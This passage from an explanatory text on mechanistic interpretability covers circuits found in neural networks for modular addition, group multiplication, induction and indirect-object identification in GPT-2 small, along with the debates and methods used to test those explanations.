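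Later work has questioned how different clocks and pizzas are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a number's remainders after division by several suitable divisors identify it. In the networks, neurons with the same frequency respond to numbers at almost regular intervals. One group in a pizza network from Zhong and colleagues has frequency 15 and an interval of 59/15, or about 3.93, so a neuron in this group that responds strongly to one number also responds to the numbers four above and four below it. Each group narrows the answer to a set of spaced-out candidates, and together the groups single out one.

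The 2025 paper found the same pattern in a clock network, but acknowledges that the two kinds of network differ at a lower level. The claims are therefore compatible. The general description covers both kinds, but predicting which pairs will get weak scores still requires knowing whether a network is a clock or a pizza. The labels are also not settled. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), which compares four network designs on the same task, describes the two transformer designs only as "claimed to learn" clocks and pizzas.

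### The dispute over group multiplication

The clock and pizza algorithms came from different network designs. In a related case, two teams studied the same design on the same task and disagreed about the algorithm. The task was to combine elements of a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Addition modulo 113 is a simple example. A harder one is S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Given two rearrangements, a network has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as both in succession. The networks had one hidden layer and no attention.

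Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm for all finite groups. It uses representations, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. In their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b) and multiplies them to get ρ(ab). It scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)·ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. The trace is largest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the Fourier algorithm is a special case.

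In Chughtai and colleagues' main S5 network, two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits, and the embeddings contained almost nothing else. They also reported finding ρ(ab) in the neurons' activations. Networks with different starting weights learned different representations. They took this as support for a weak form of universality, in which networks share general principles but studying one does not reveal the particular circuits in another.

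Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). They noticed that the rearrangements' contributions to a neuron took only a few distinct values. All the rearrangements in a family called a coset gave the same value. For example, one coset contains every rearrangement that moves the object in place 5 to place 2.

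Suppose a neuron is used to check whether two rearrangements together move an object from place 5 to place 1. The first moves the object to some place k, so the second must move place k to place 1. In an example from Stander and colleagues, the first rearrangement contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 as k goes from 1 to 5. The second contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which place it moves to place 1. The two contributions cancel if and only if the places match. Otherwise, the neuron fires if the total is positive, and a second neuron with the signs reversed fires if it is negative. If either fires, the network can rule out every answer that moves place 5 to place 1. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of places, are enough to identify any rearrangement of five objects.

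Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5. In 126 of them, removing all the neurons that did not follow cosets left accuracy unchanged. Reversing the sign of one rearrangement's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both had no effect, as the account predicts. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value lowered the loss, which would make sense if a single neuron can then detect mismatches in both directions. They argued that cosets could also explain the earlier findings about logits. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for a one-dimensional representation that records whether a rearrangement is odd or even.

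### How a third paper reconciled them

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had described the neurons correctly. Chughtai and colleagues had observed that each neuron uses a single representation, and Stander and colleagues had observed that its inputs are roughly constant on cosets. Both properties follow from what Wu and colleagues call a ρ-set, a finite set of vectors that the representation's matrices permute. For the main representation of S5, this set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each of the 120 matrices maps any of these vectors to one of the same five, so a neuron that projects the result onto a fixed direction gets at most five values.

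This account also explains a puzzling result from the first paper, where networks learned one four-dimensional representation of S5 much more often than another of the same size. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors in the ρ-set. The common representation has five vectors in its set and needs 25 neurons, while the rarer one has ten and needs 100.

Chughtai and colleagues overclaimed when they concluded that the neurons multiply matrices, because they had not worked out how ReLU neurons would do it. Stander and colleagues also overclaimed when they said they had completely reverse-engineered the networks. Many different sets of weights would make a neuron's inputs cancel on the right pairs, but some of them would produce a network that performs badly, and their account did not explain why training produced weights that work. Both papers had passed peer review, and Lan,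 Oozeer and colleagues (2026) cite the dispute in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* to argue for auditing such claims.

Wu and colleagues repeated the earlier interventions on a network that the coset account could not fit and got results in the same direction as before, so the interventions could not decide between the explanations. They therefore tried to turn each explanation into a proof of the network's accuracy. A program uses the explanation to build an idealised network and calculates how far the correct answer's logit exceeds the others. It then calculates the maximum amount by which the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is larger than this difference, the real network must give the correct answer. A good explanation should allow the program to prove high accuracy in less time than it takes to run the network on every input.

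Wu and colleagues applied this test to 100 networks trained on S5. The coset explanation gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0 per cent for all of them. The ρ-set explanation gave a minimum of at least 95 per cent for 45 networks, but 0 per cent for roughly half. The ρ-set check took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input.

A successful proof is strong evidence for an explanation, but a failed one is weaker evidence against it, because the program's assumptions may have been too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues accept that cosets explain part of what the networks do. They found that many of the networks for which their own proof had failed did depart from the ρ-set structure, for example by leaving out some pairs of vectors. They claim to understand only about half of the 100 networks, although all had the same design and learned the same task.

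## Induction heads and repeated text

Induction heads are attention heads that continue patterns that have already occurred in the text. If token B followed token A earlier and A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely. The rule works for any A and B, even a pair that never occurred in training. Researchers have found induction heads in almost every multi-layer transformer they have checked, including models trained on ordinary text.

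Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads in 2021 in a two-layer model without MLP layers. In 2022 a larger group there proposed that these heads might account for most of what language models learn from their prompts. Later studies have found the heads in many more models, but also that the heads explain less than the 2022 paper suggested.

### How two heads continue a repeated name

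Suppose a story mentions "The Dursleys", which the model reads as "The", "D", "urs" and "leys", and the text later reaches "The D". To predict "urs", the model has to find the earlier "D" and copy the token after it. A one-layer model can't do this, because nothing at the position of "urs" shows which token came before it. Two heads in different layers can:

1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it, and adds a mark for that earlier token to the residual stream.
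2. An induction head in the second layer compares the current token, "D", with the marks at earlier positions, and attends to the position where they match.
3. The induction head's OV matrices copy the token at that position, which raises the logit of "urs".

| Earlier position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head | Does the mark match "D"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | none | no |
| 2 | D | The | no |
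| 3 | urs | D | yes |
| 4 | leys | urs | no |

The induction head attends to "urs" and not to the earlier "D" because it matches marks, not the tokens themselves.

The same steps appear in the attention score xᵢ · QK · xⱼ, where i is the current position. By the second layer, xⱼ is a sum that includes the first head's output. Let e(j) be the vector for the token at position j, and OV₁ the previous-token head's matrices. If that head attends only to the previous position, then

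xⱼ = e(j) + OV₁ · e(j−1) + outputs of other heads

and the induction head's score includes the term

e(i) · QK₂ · OV₁ · e(j−1)

This term compares the current token with the token before position j. In an induction head, the product QK₂ · OV₁ makes the term large when the two tokens match. The part of the score that comes from xⱼ is called the key, so Elhage and colleagues named this arrangement K-composition.

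The researchers checked the account in two ways. First, they examined the weights and found that all the model's induction heads scored very high on both matching a token with itself and copying. Second, they gave the model a string of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right places even though ordinary word patterns couldn't help. After publication, the researchers found a bug in the code behind one diagram. The corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the real circuit is somewhat more complicated than the two-head version.

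Some models use a different mechanism. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reported evidence that in GPT-2 an earlier head can find the previous occurrence of the current token and copy its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there.

Weights are hard to analyse in large models, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, which they call prefix matching, and it must raise the attended token's logit. A head can therefore count as an induction head even if nobody has traced its circuit.

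### The sudden change in training

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, and saved copies of each during training. They wanted to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text in its prompt without any change to its weights. They measured it by how much lower the model's loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th.

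In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the right token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability. The rise came after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, which for large models was 1 to 2 per cent of the total. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models did not develop induction heads and showed little in-context learning.

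The change also made some predictions worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys" after an earlier mention, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both earlier times. A head that copies whatever followed a word's last occurrence would make this mistake.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied how induction heads form in a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task. They proved that training could change the weights in only 19 independent directions, and found in experiments that three of these accounted for the induction head. The time the head took to appear grew with the square of the context length. The theory covers a simplified case, but researchers could test this precise prediction in ordinary models.

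### The case for a larger role

The timing suggests a connection, but something else could have caused both changes. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture so that each key could mix in the key from the previous position, which lets a single layer form induction heads. With this alteration, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

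The strongest evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" comes from more than 50,000 ablations of individual attention heads. They showed that almost all in-context learning in small models without MLP layers came from induction heads. The paper has no ablations for the full-scale models.

The evidence for large models consisted partly of examples. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model attended to the matching words when a sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another handled lists with lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. This head put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. Both heads also passed the test with random tokens.

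Olsson and colleagues argued that a head could do this by matching similar meanings instead of identical tokens. They also argued that because small and large models gave such similar measurements, the same mechanism was probably at work in both. They graded their own evidence:

| Claim | Small models without MLP layers | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
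| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

"Medium" seems generous for the last entry, which rests mainly on timing and on analogy with small models. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that models might learn to combine heads in many ways at the same point in training, with induction heads as only one result, and that the mechanism might change later in training even if the score stayed constant.

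Another reason for caution is that the score missed much of what a large model gets from its prompt. The score was about the same for a two-layer model and for the 13-billion-parameter one, because the large model gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens.

### The heads in later models

The narrower finding, that transformers form these heads, has held up well. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examined eight small open models and found that the top head in each had a prefix-matching score between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 expected by chance. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) found induction heads in SpiritLM, which handles both speech and text. Of the 50 highest-scoring heads for speech and the 50 for text, 25 were the same. Induction heads also form part of larger circuits, including the one GPT-2 small uses to choose the name that completes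 a sentence.

Attempts to prevent induction heads from forming suggest that training strongly favours copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports that when researchers reset the heads' weights during training, the model formed more of them than usual. When they penalised the heads' typical attention pattern, two settings of the penalty weakened the pattern, but the model still learned to repeat random sequences, apparently by reading the information from a neighbouring position. Testing only for the usual pattern could therefore miss some copying.

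A model needs fewer induction heads if another part does the copying. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 induction heads on one test, while models with a built-in copying mechanism had four.

Ablations also confirm that induction heads matter for tasks close to copying. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. But other parts of a model can matter just as much. *Reading Without a Reader* reports that in the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters), removing the top induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while removing the MLP layer at the same depth lowered it by 2.16.

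### Few-shot tasks and function-vector heads

The larger claim had less support when researchers measured in-context learning differently. In few-shot learning, a prompt gives several examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and the model must complete a new one. Researchers had traced this ability to function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task. Adding those outputs while the model processes a prompt without useful examples can make it perform the task.

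*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over prompts for a task. They then inserted this average into prompts with shuffled answers and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

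The top 2 per cent of heads on each measure barely overlapped. In seven models the two sets shared no heads, and in the others they overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent. But the measures were correlated, and function-vector heads were typically at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Ablating induction heads could therefore remove some heads that also carried information about the task.

Yin and Steinhardt first ablated the top 1 to 20 per cent of heads on each measure and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, as earlier studies had found. They then repeated the experiment but left the top function-vector heads intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while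 leaving the top induction heads intact still greatly reduced accuracy.

The result was reversed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed in larger models. The two papers measured different abilities, so they disagree less than they seem to. The 2025 paper still weakens the case that induction heads are the main mechanism for few-shot learning in larger models.

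The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt picked them by their effect on few-shot tasks but picked induction heads by their attention to random tokens. They used different tasks for selection and testing, which reduces this bias but does not remove it. The bias can't explain why removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random heads.

Induction heads may still help models learn to do few-shot tasks. In the Pythia models, they appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time as the induction heads appeared. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early on and lost them later, but Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function-vector head become an induction head. They suggest that learning induction helps models learn the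 more complex function-vector mechanism. Testing this would require removing induction heads during training, which they did not do.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same division in three more models. Removing function-vector heads did more harm to few-shot accuracy, and removing induction heads did more harm to the use of long contexts. The effect of removing induction heads grew at later positions in the text, while that of removing function-vector heads largely levelled off. Models that gained layers during training or reused the same layers relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did.

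### Copying tokens and copying words

Olsson and colleagues had suggested that one head could copy both exact tokens and meanings. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that mostly different heads do these two jobs in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Feucht and colleagues tested attention heads using words made of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They put the word after a string of random tokens and then repeated the string. They took each head's output just before the word was due to reappear and patched it into a run where the first half of the prompt was different. If this made "ax" more likely, the head had helped to predict a token two places ahead, which suggests that it was carrying the whole word. They call these concept induction heads. To find token induction heads, they used random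 tokens instead of words and measured the effect on the next token.

Token heads tended to attend to the next token to copy, and concept heads to the end of the next word. The top token heads and top concept heads overlapped little, though a few heads seemed to perform both functions. Removing token heads from Llama-2-7b stopped it from copying nonsense but left translation intact. Removing concept heads damaged translation and the model's ability to produce synonyms and antonyms, but not exact copying. Neither ablation stopped the model from copying lists of English words, which it can do with either type of head. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b gave similar results, but the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

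Removing the top 32 token heads from Llama-2-7b caused it to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to copy. For example, "in many cases" became "many times". After the same ablation, Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a one-line expression.

Feucht and colleagues then patched the outputs of 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. When the first prompt asked for the word for "child", Llama-2-7b answered the second with the Chinese word for "child". Patching function-vector heads between translation prompts instead changed the output language and kept the meaning. The concept heads therefore supplied the word's meaning, while the function-vector heads supplied the task of putting it into a given language. The two roles are not fully separate, however, since the head with the highest concept score in both Llama models also had the highest function-vector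 score.

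## How GPT-2 small picks the right name

GPT-2 small chooses a name using a circuit that combines induction heads with several other kinds of attention head. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research studied how the model completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", since John is the one giving the drink. They explained the choice with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. As far as they knew, this was the largest attempt yet to trace a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output.

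The researchers chose the task partly because they expected to succeed at it. It has a right answer and seems to need a few distinct steps, and a program can generate as many prompts as the experiments require. In a companion post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification*, they call this approach "streetlight interpretability" and warn that the task is probably easier to explain than most of what language models do. Readers can try much of the work themselves in TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a public notebook that attempts to replicate the analysis.

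### The task and the control prompts

The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave", while John is the subject. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with names from a list of 100 and with common places and objects. Either name could come first. Across 100,000 prompts, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the subject's. At that difference, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of prompts.

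However, the model gave the right name an average probability of only 49 per cent. The circuit explains why the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", but not why it would continue with a name at all.

The average also hides some failures. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ronakrm ran the model on all 9 million prompts that one half of the templates allows, and found that it ranked the subject above the indirect object in 1.348 per cent of them. When the subject was Lisa and the indirect object was Katie, the two names had almost the same logit on average. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent for the same model, so the success rate also depends on the prompts or the scoring rule.

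Wang and colleagues paired each prompt with a control prompt that had three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name occurs twice and there is no single right answer. Replacing a head's output with its output on the control prompt therefore removes information about which name to choose and leaves most other information in place.

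They also used control prompts for ablation, replacing a head's output with its average over control prompts from the same template. In an early version of the study, they averaged over the original prompts instead. That average still carried the information that a name was repeated, though not which one, so ablating the heads that detect repetition seemed to do little harm, and the team almost missed their importance.

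### The steps from input to output

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice and writing down the one that is left. Wang and colleagues concluded that the heads do something similar:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and add a signal about its position to the residual stream.
2. Previous-token heads mark "went" as the word that came after "John". At the second "John", induction heads match this mark and attend to "went". Their output also signals where the first "John" was.
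3. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy the signal to the last position.
4. Name-mover heads, which also act at the final "to", look for names earlier in the sentence. The signal lowers their attention to "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it, which raises its logit.

The third step works through the attention score, xᵢ · QK · xⱼ. The S-inhibition heads change xᵢ, the vector at the final "to", and this changes which earlier positions get a high score from the name movers.

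The table lists all 26 heads. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, and both counts start from zero.

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" |
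| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies |

### Heads that write the answer

The team found the heads in roughly the opposite order, starting from the output, using path patching, a method they introduced in this paper. In each experiment, they patched the path from one head to a chosen receiver with the head's output on the control prompt and measured how far the logit difference fell.

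The first receiver was the final vector that the model turns into logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference considerably, which means these heads normally push the output directly towards "Mary". Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so these two normally push the output away from "Mary".

Wang and colleagues found that the first three heads gave, on average, 59 per cent of their attention to the right name. They guessed that each head copies whichever name it attends to. If so, the more a head attends to a name, the more it should raise that name's logit. It did, with a correlation above 0.81.

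The team also tested whether the heads' weights copy names in general. They took the vector at a name after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a head's OV matrices and converted the result into logits, which simulates a head that attends only to that name. For all three heads, the name had one of the five highest logits in more than 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The evidence for copying is strong because it comes from the weights as well as from behaviour on the prompts.

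Heads 10.7 and 11.10, which the team called negative name movers, also attend to names but lower their logits. When the team reversed the sign of the OV matrices, these heads passed the copying test in 98 per cent of cases, compared with 12 per cent for an average head.

### Why the name movers attend to "Mary"

A head that copies names could just as well copy "John", so Wang and colleagues looked for earlier heads that affect where the name movers attend. They concentrated on the queries, which come from the final "to", because "Mary" occurs so early in the sentence that its position can hold little information about the task.

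Path patching into the name movers' queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", as expected if these heads normally reduce their attention to "John".

These S-inhibition heads put about half of their attention on the second "John". They could be sending the name movers a token signal, which would lower attention to the name "John" wherever it occurs, or a position signal, which would lower attention to the place where the first "John" stood, whatever name is there.

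To separate the two, the team patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from specially altered prompts. For example, they swapped the first two names to get "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The repeated name is still John, so the token signal stays the same. But the first "John" is now where "Mary" was, so the position signal steers the name movers away from "Mary" in the original prompt. Other prompts replaced the names with random ones or made Mary the subject. The logit differences after patching were:

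| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results fairly well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

Here P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. T is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or inverted token signal. With both signals inverted, the formula gives −3.30, close to the measured −3.16, and the model prefers "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Position affects the model's preference more than the name itself does.

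The position signal probably encodes the distance between the two mentions of "John" rather than where the first one appears in the sentence. When the team patched from prompts with longer openings, which moved both mentions by the same amount, the logit difference hardly changed. They regarded this as preliminary evidence and could not say exactly what either signal consists of.

### Detecting the repeated name

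The S-inhibition heads carry information about the first "John" but attend to the second, so earlier heads must have moved that information to the second "John". The team patched paths into the S-inhibition heads' values, which determine what these heads copy, and found four earlier heads that mattered. At the second "John", heads 0.1 and 3.0 attended to the first "John", while heads 5.5 and 6.9 attended to "went", the word after the first "John".

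The attention patterns of heads 0.1 and 3.0 suggested that they look for earlier occurrences of the current token. If so, they should do the same outside the task, so the team gave the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. Both heads were among the three that attended most to the previous occurrence of each token.

A head that attends to the word after an earlier occurrence of the current word looks like an induction head. On the random sequences, 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five heads with the strongest induction pattern, and both helped to predict the next token. Path patching into their keys at "went" showed that they rely on two previous-token heads, 4.11 and 2.2. On random text, these two attended to the previous token more strongly than any other heads in the model.

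If the duplicate-token and induction heads are the source of the position signal, changing the positions in their input should have almost the same effect as changing the S-inhibition heads directly. When the team patched in these heads' outputs from prompts with altered positions, the logit difference fell at least 88 per cent as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Patching from prompts with a different repeated name in the same positions caused less than 8 per cent of that fall. The duplicate-token and induction heads therefore pass on the repeated name's position but very little about its identity. The S-inhibition heads may get the name directly from the second "John", since they attend to it.

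Induction heads normally raise the logit of the token they attend to, which here would be "went". In this circuit, later heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John". The team did not work out how this happens. They also did not examine the weights of the duplicate-token heads closely enough to confirm that these heads match identical tokens and copy positions. The evidence is therefore weaker for the early part of the circuit than for the name movers.

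The other three heads at the second "John", 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, have less distinct attention patterns. The team found them through their effect on the S-inhibition heads' keys and suggested that they amplify the position signal. On ordinary text, 0.10 mostly attends to the current token, but if that token is a repeated name, it attends to the earlier occurrence. It did not show up in the test with random tokens, which contained few names.

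### Backup and negative name movers

Each class contains several heads with similar roles, so the team checked whether they had missed any name movers by ablating all three known ones at once. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent.

When the team repeated the path patching on the ablated model, they found that other heads had taken over. Some had contributed slightly to the right answer before and now contributed much more. The team selected the eight with the largest effects that were not already in another class, and called them backup name movers. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to one of the mentions of "John". The cut-off for the group was arbitrary, and the team acknowledged that they had not studied these heads thoroughly.

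The negative name movers also changed. They opposed "Mary" less, and 10.7 began to support it slightly. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, later explained most of this. They found that 10.7 behaves the same way in all kinds of text. If earlier layers predict a token that has already occurred, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and 10.7 lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

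To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. The head kept 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text. This explanation is therefore much broader than the original one, which covered only sentences with two names.

Copy suppression helps explain why ablating the name movers reduces the logit difference so little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the name movers add 4 to the logit difference, the negative name movers subtract 1.5, and the backups add nothing, for a total of 2.5. If the other heads didn't change, ablating the name movers would leave −1.5. But without the name movers, the negative heads have little to suppress, so their contribution rises from −1.5 to 0. If the backups now add 2.3, the total is 2.3, only slightly lower than before. The negative heads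 account for 1.5 of the 3.8 that the other heads make up, or 39 per cent, which is the share McDougall and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small.

The backups respond in the opposite way from the negative heads. They attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, so they attend more to "Mary" when the name movers are removed. McDougall and colleagues found that this response does not depend much on the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary", but they did not identify what it does depend on.

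Wang and colleagues suspected that backups form because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, so the model has to cope without them. Dropout may encourage backups in GPT-2, but it cannot be the whole explanation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one often became more important.

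This compensation also occurs outside sentences with two names. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it on ordinary text in several families of models. It varied a great deal between prompts and was usually incomplete, though it sometimes exceeded the original effect.

Wang and colleagues suggested that a model might have heads that work against its own answer because they limit the penalty for confident mistakes. McDougall and colleagues found some support for this, since removing head 10.7's direct effect made the model underconfident overall. They did not establish that this is why such heads form.

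### Faithfulness

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the 26 heads are enough to explain the behaviour. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference over the prompts. To run the circuit alone, they ablated every other head, as well as the circuit's own heads at positions where those heads were not supposed to act. This left 1.1 per cent of all combinations of head and position.

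Faithfulness compares the circuit with the full model:

|F(M) − F(C)|

A smaller value is better. Suppose the model's logit differences on three prompts are 4, 3 and 2, and the circuit's are 3, 3 and 1.5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the score is 0.5. Because the formula averages before subtracting, errors in opposite directions cancel. A circuit with differences of 2, 3 and 4 would get a perfect score of 0 even though it differs from the model on two of the three prompts.

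The real circuit's score was 0.46, meaning that its average fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56. The circuit therefore recovered 87 per cent of the model's average. The team left all the MLP layers intact, so this result includes their contribution.

For comparison, the team built a smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup name movers or the three less distinct heads. It did even better on faithfulness, with a score of 0.1. By that measure alone, it would be the better explanation, even though it leaves out heads that strongly affect the answer, so the team added two more criteria.

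### Completeness

A complete circuit also includes parts that become important only when others are missing, so the circuit and the model should respond in the same way when both lose the same components. For every subset K of the circuit, this difference should be small:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

For example, suppose a proposed circuit contains the three name movers (K) but no backups, and the circuit and the full model both score 3. If K is removed from both, the circuit can no longer copy a name and its score falls to 0, while the full model's score falls only to 2.8 because the backups take over. The difference of 2.8 shows that the circuit is missing something, even though its faithfulness was perfect.

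The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. The team instead tested random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the circuit passed, with small differences in every case. The 13-head circuit did much worse on these tests.

They then searched for subsets that would make the circuit fail. A program started with an empty set, repeatedly drew a random sample of heads, and added the one whose removal changed the circuit's score most. The resulting subsets produced differences of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. In this search, the 26-head circuit was about as incomplete as the 13-head one.

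One of the subsets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Because the subsets mixed several classes of head, the team could not tell from them what the circuit was missing. The failure is serious because, for some combinations of missing heads, the circuit is almost no use for predicting what the full model will do. It describes the intact model much better than one with heads removed.

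One of the researchers also reported a stricter test in a comment on the companion post. The test scrambles any information that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Afterwards, 50 per cent of the logit difference remained, or 22 per cent in a more restrictive version of the test. Later studies have challenged the circuit in other ways.

### Minimality

The last criterion is meant to exclude heads that do nothing useful. For each component v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other components for which removing v as well makes a large difference:

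|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

The set K is needed because some heads back up others. If two heads do the same job, removing either one alone may change nothing, and both would look unnecessary. Removing one of them as part of K makes the other's contribution visible.

For example, removing S-inhibition head 8.10 reduced the circuit's logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24 when the other three S-inhibition heads had already been removed. This drop of 0.77 is about 22 per cent of the full model's logit difference, so the head is needed.

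Every head in the circuit had an effect of at least 1 per cent of the full model's score for at least one K. This threshold is low, and some of the backup heads barely met it. For instance, removing head 11.9 changed the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41.

The formula also ignores the direction of the change. This is appropriate for the negative name movers, which lower the logit difference when they are present. But name mover 9.6 also passed because removing it raised the logit difference, from 1.91 to 2.11, after the other two name movers had been removed. Passing the minimality test therefore shows that a head affects the result, but not that it has the role the explanation gives it.

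### Prompts that mislead the circuit

If the model finds the right name by excluding the repeated one, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives something away, so that both names occurred twice. The model ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23.4 per cent of these prompts, compared with 0.7 per cent of the ordinary ones. The average logit difference fell to 1.23.

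The extra sentence alone did not cause the errors, because the model preferred "John" only 0.4 per cent of the time when that sentence mentioned John instead of Mary. The team had predicted a failure that their original prompts did not contain, which supports the claim that the model relies on repetition. But they acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, and they could not fully explain the results. On these passages, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", yet the model still gets most answers right.

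### What the study leaves unexplained

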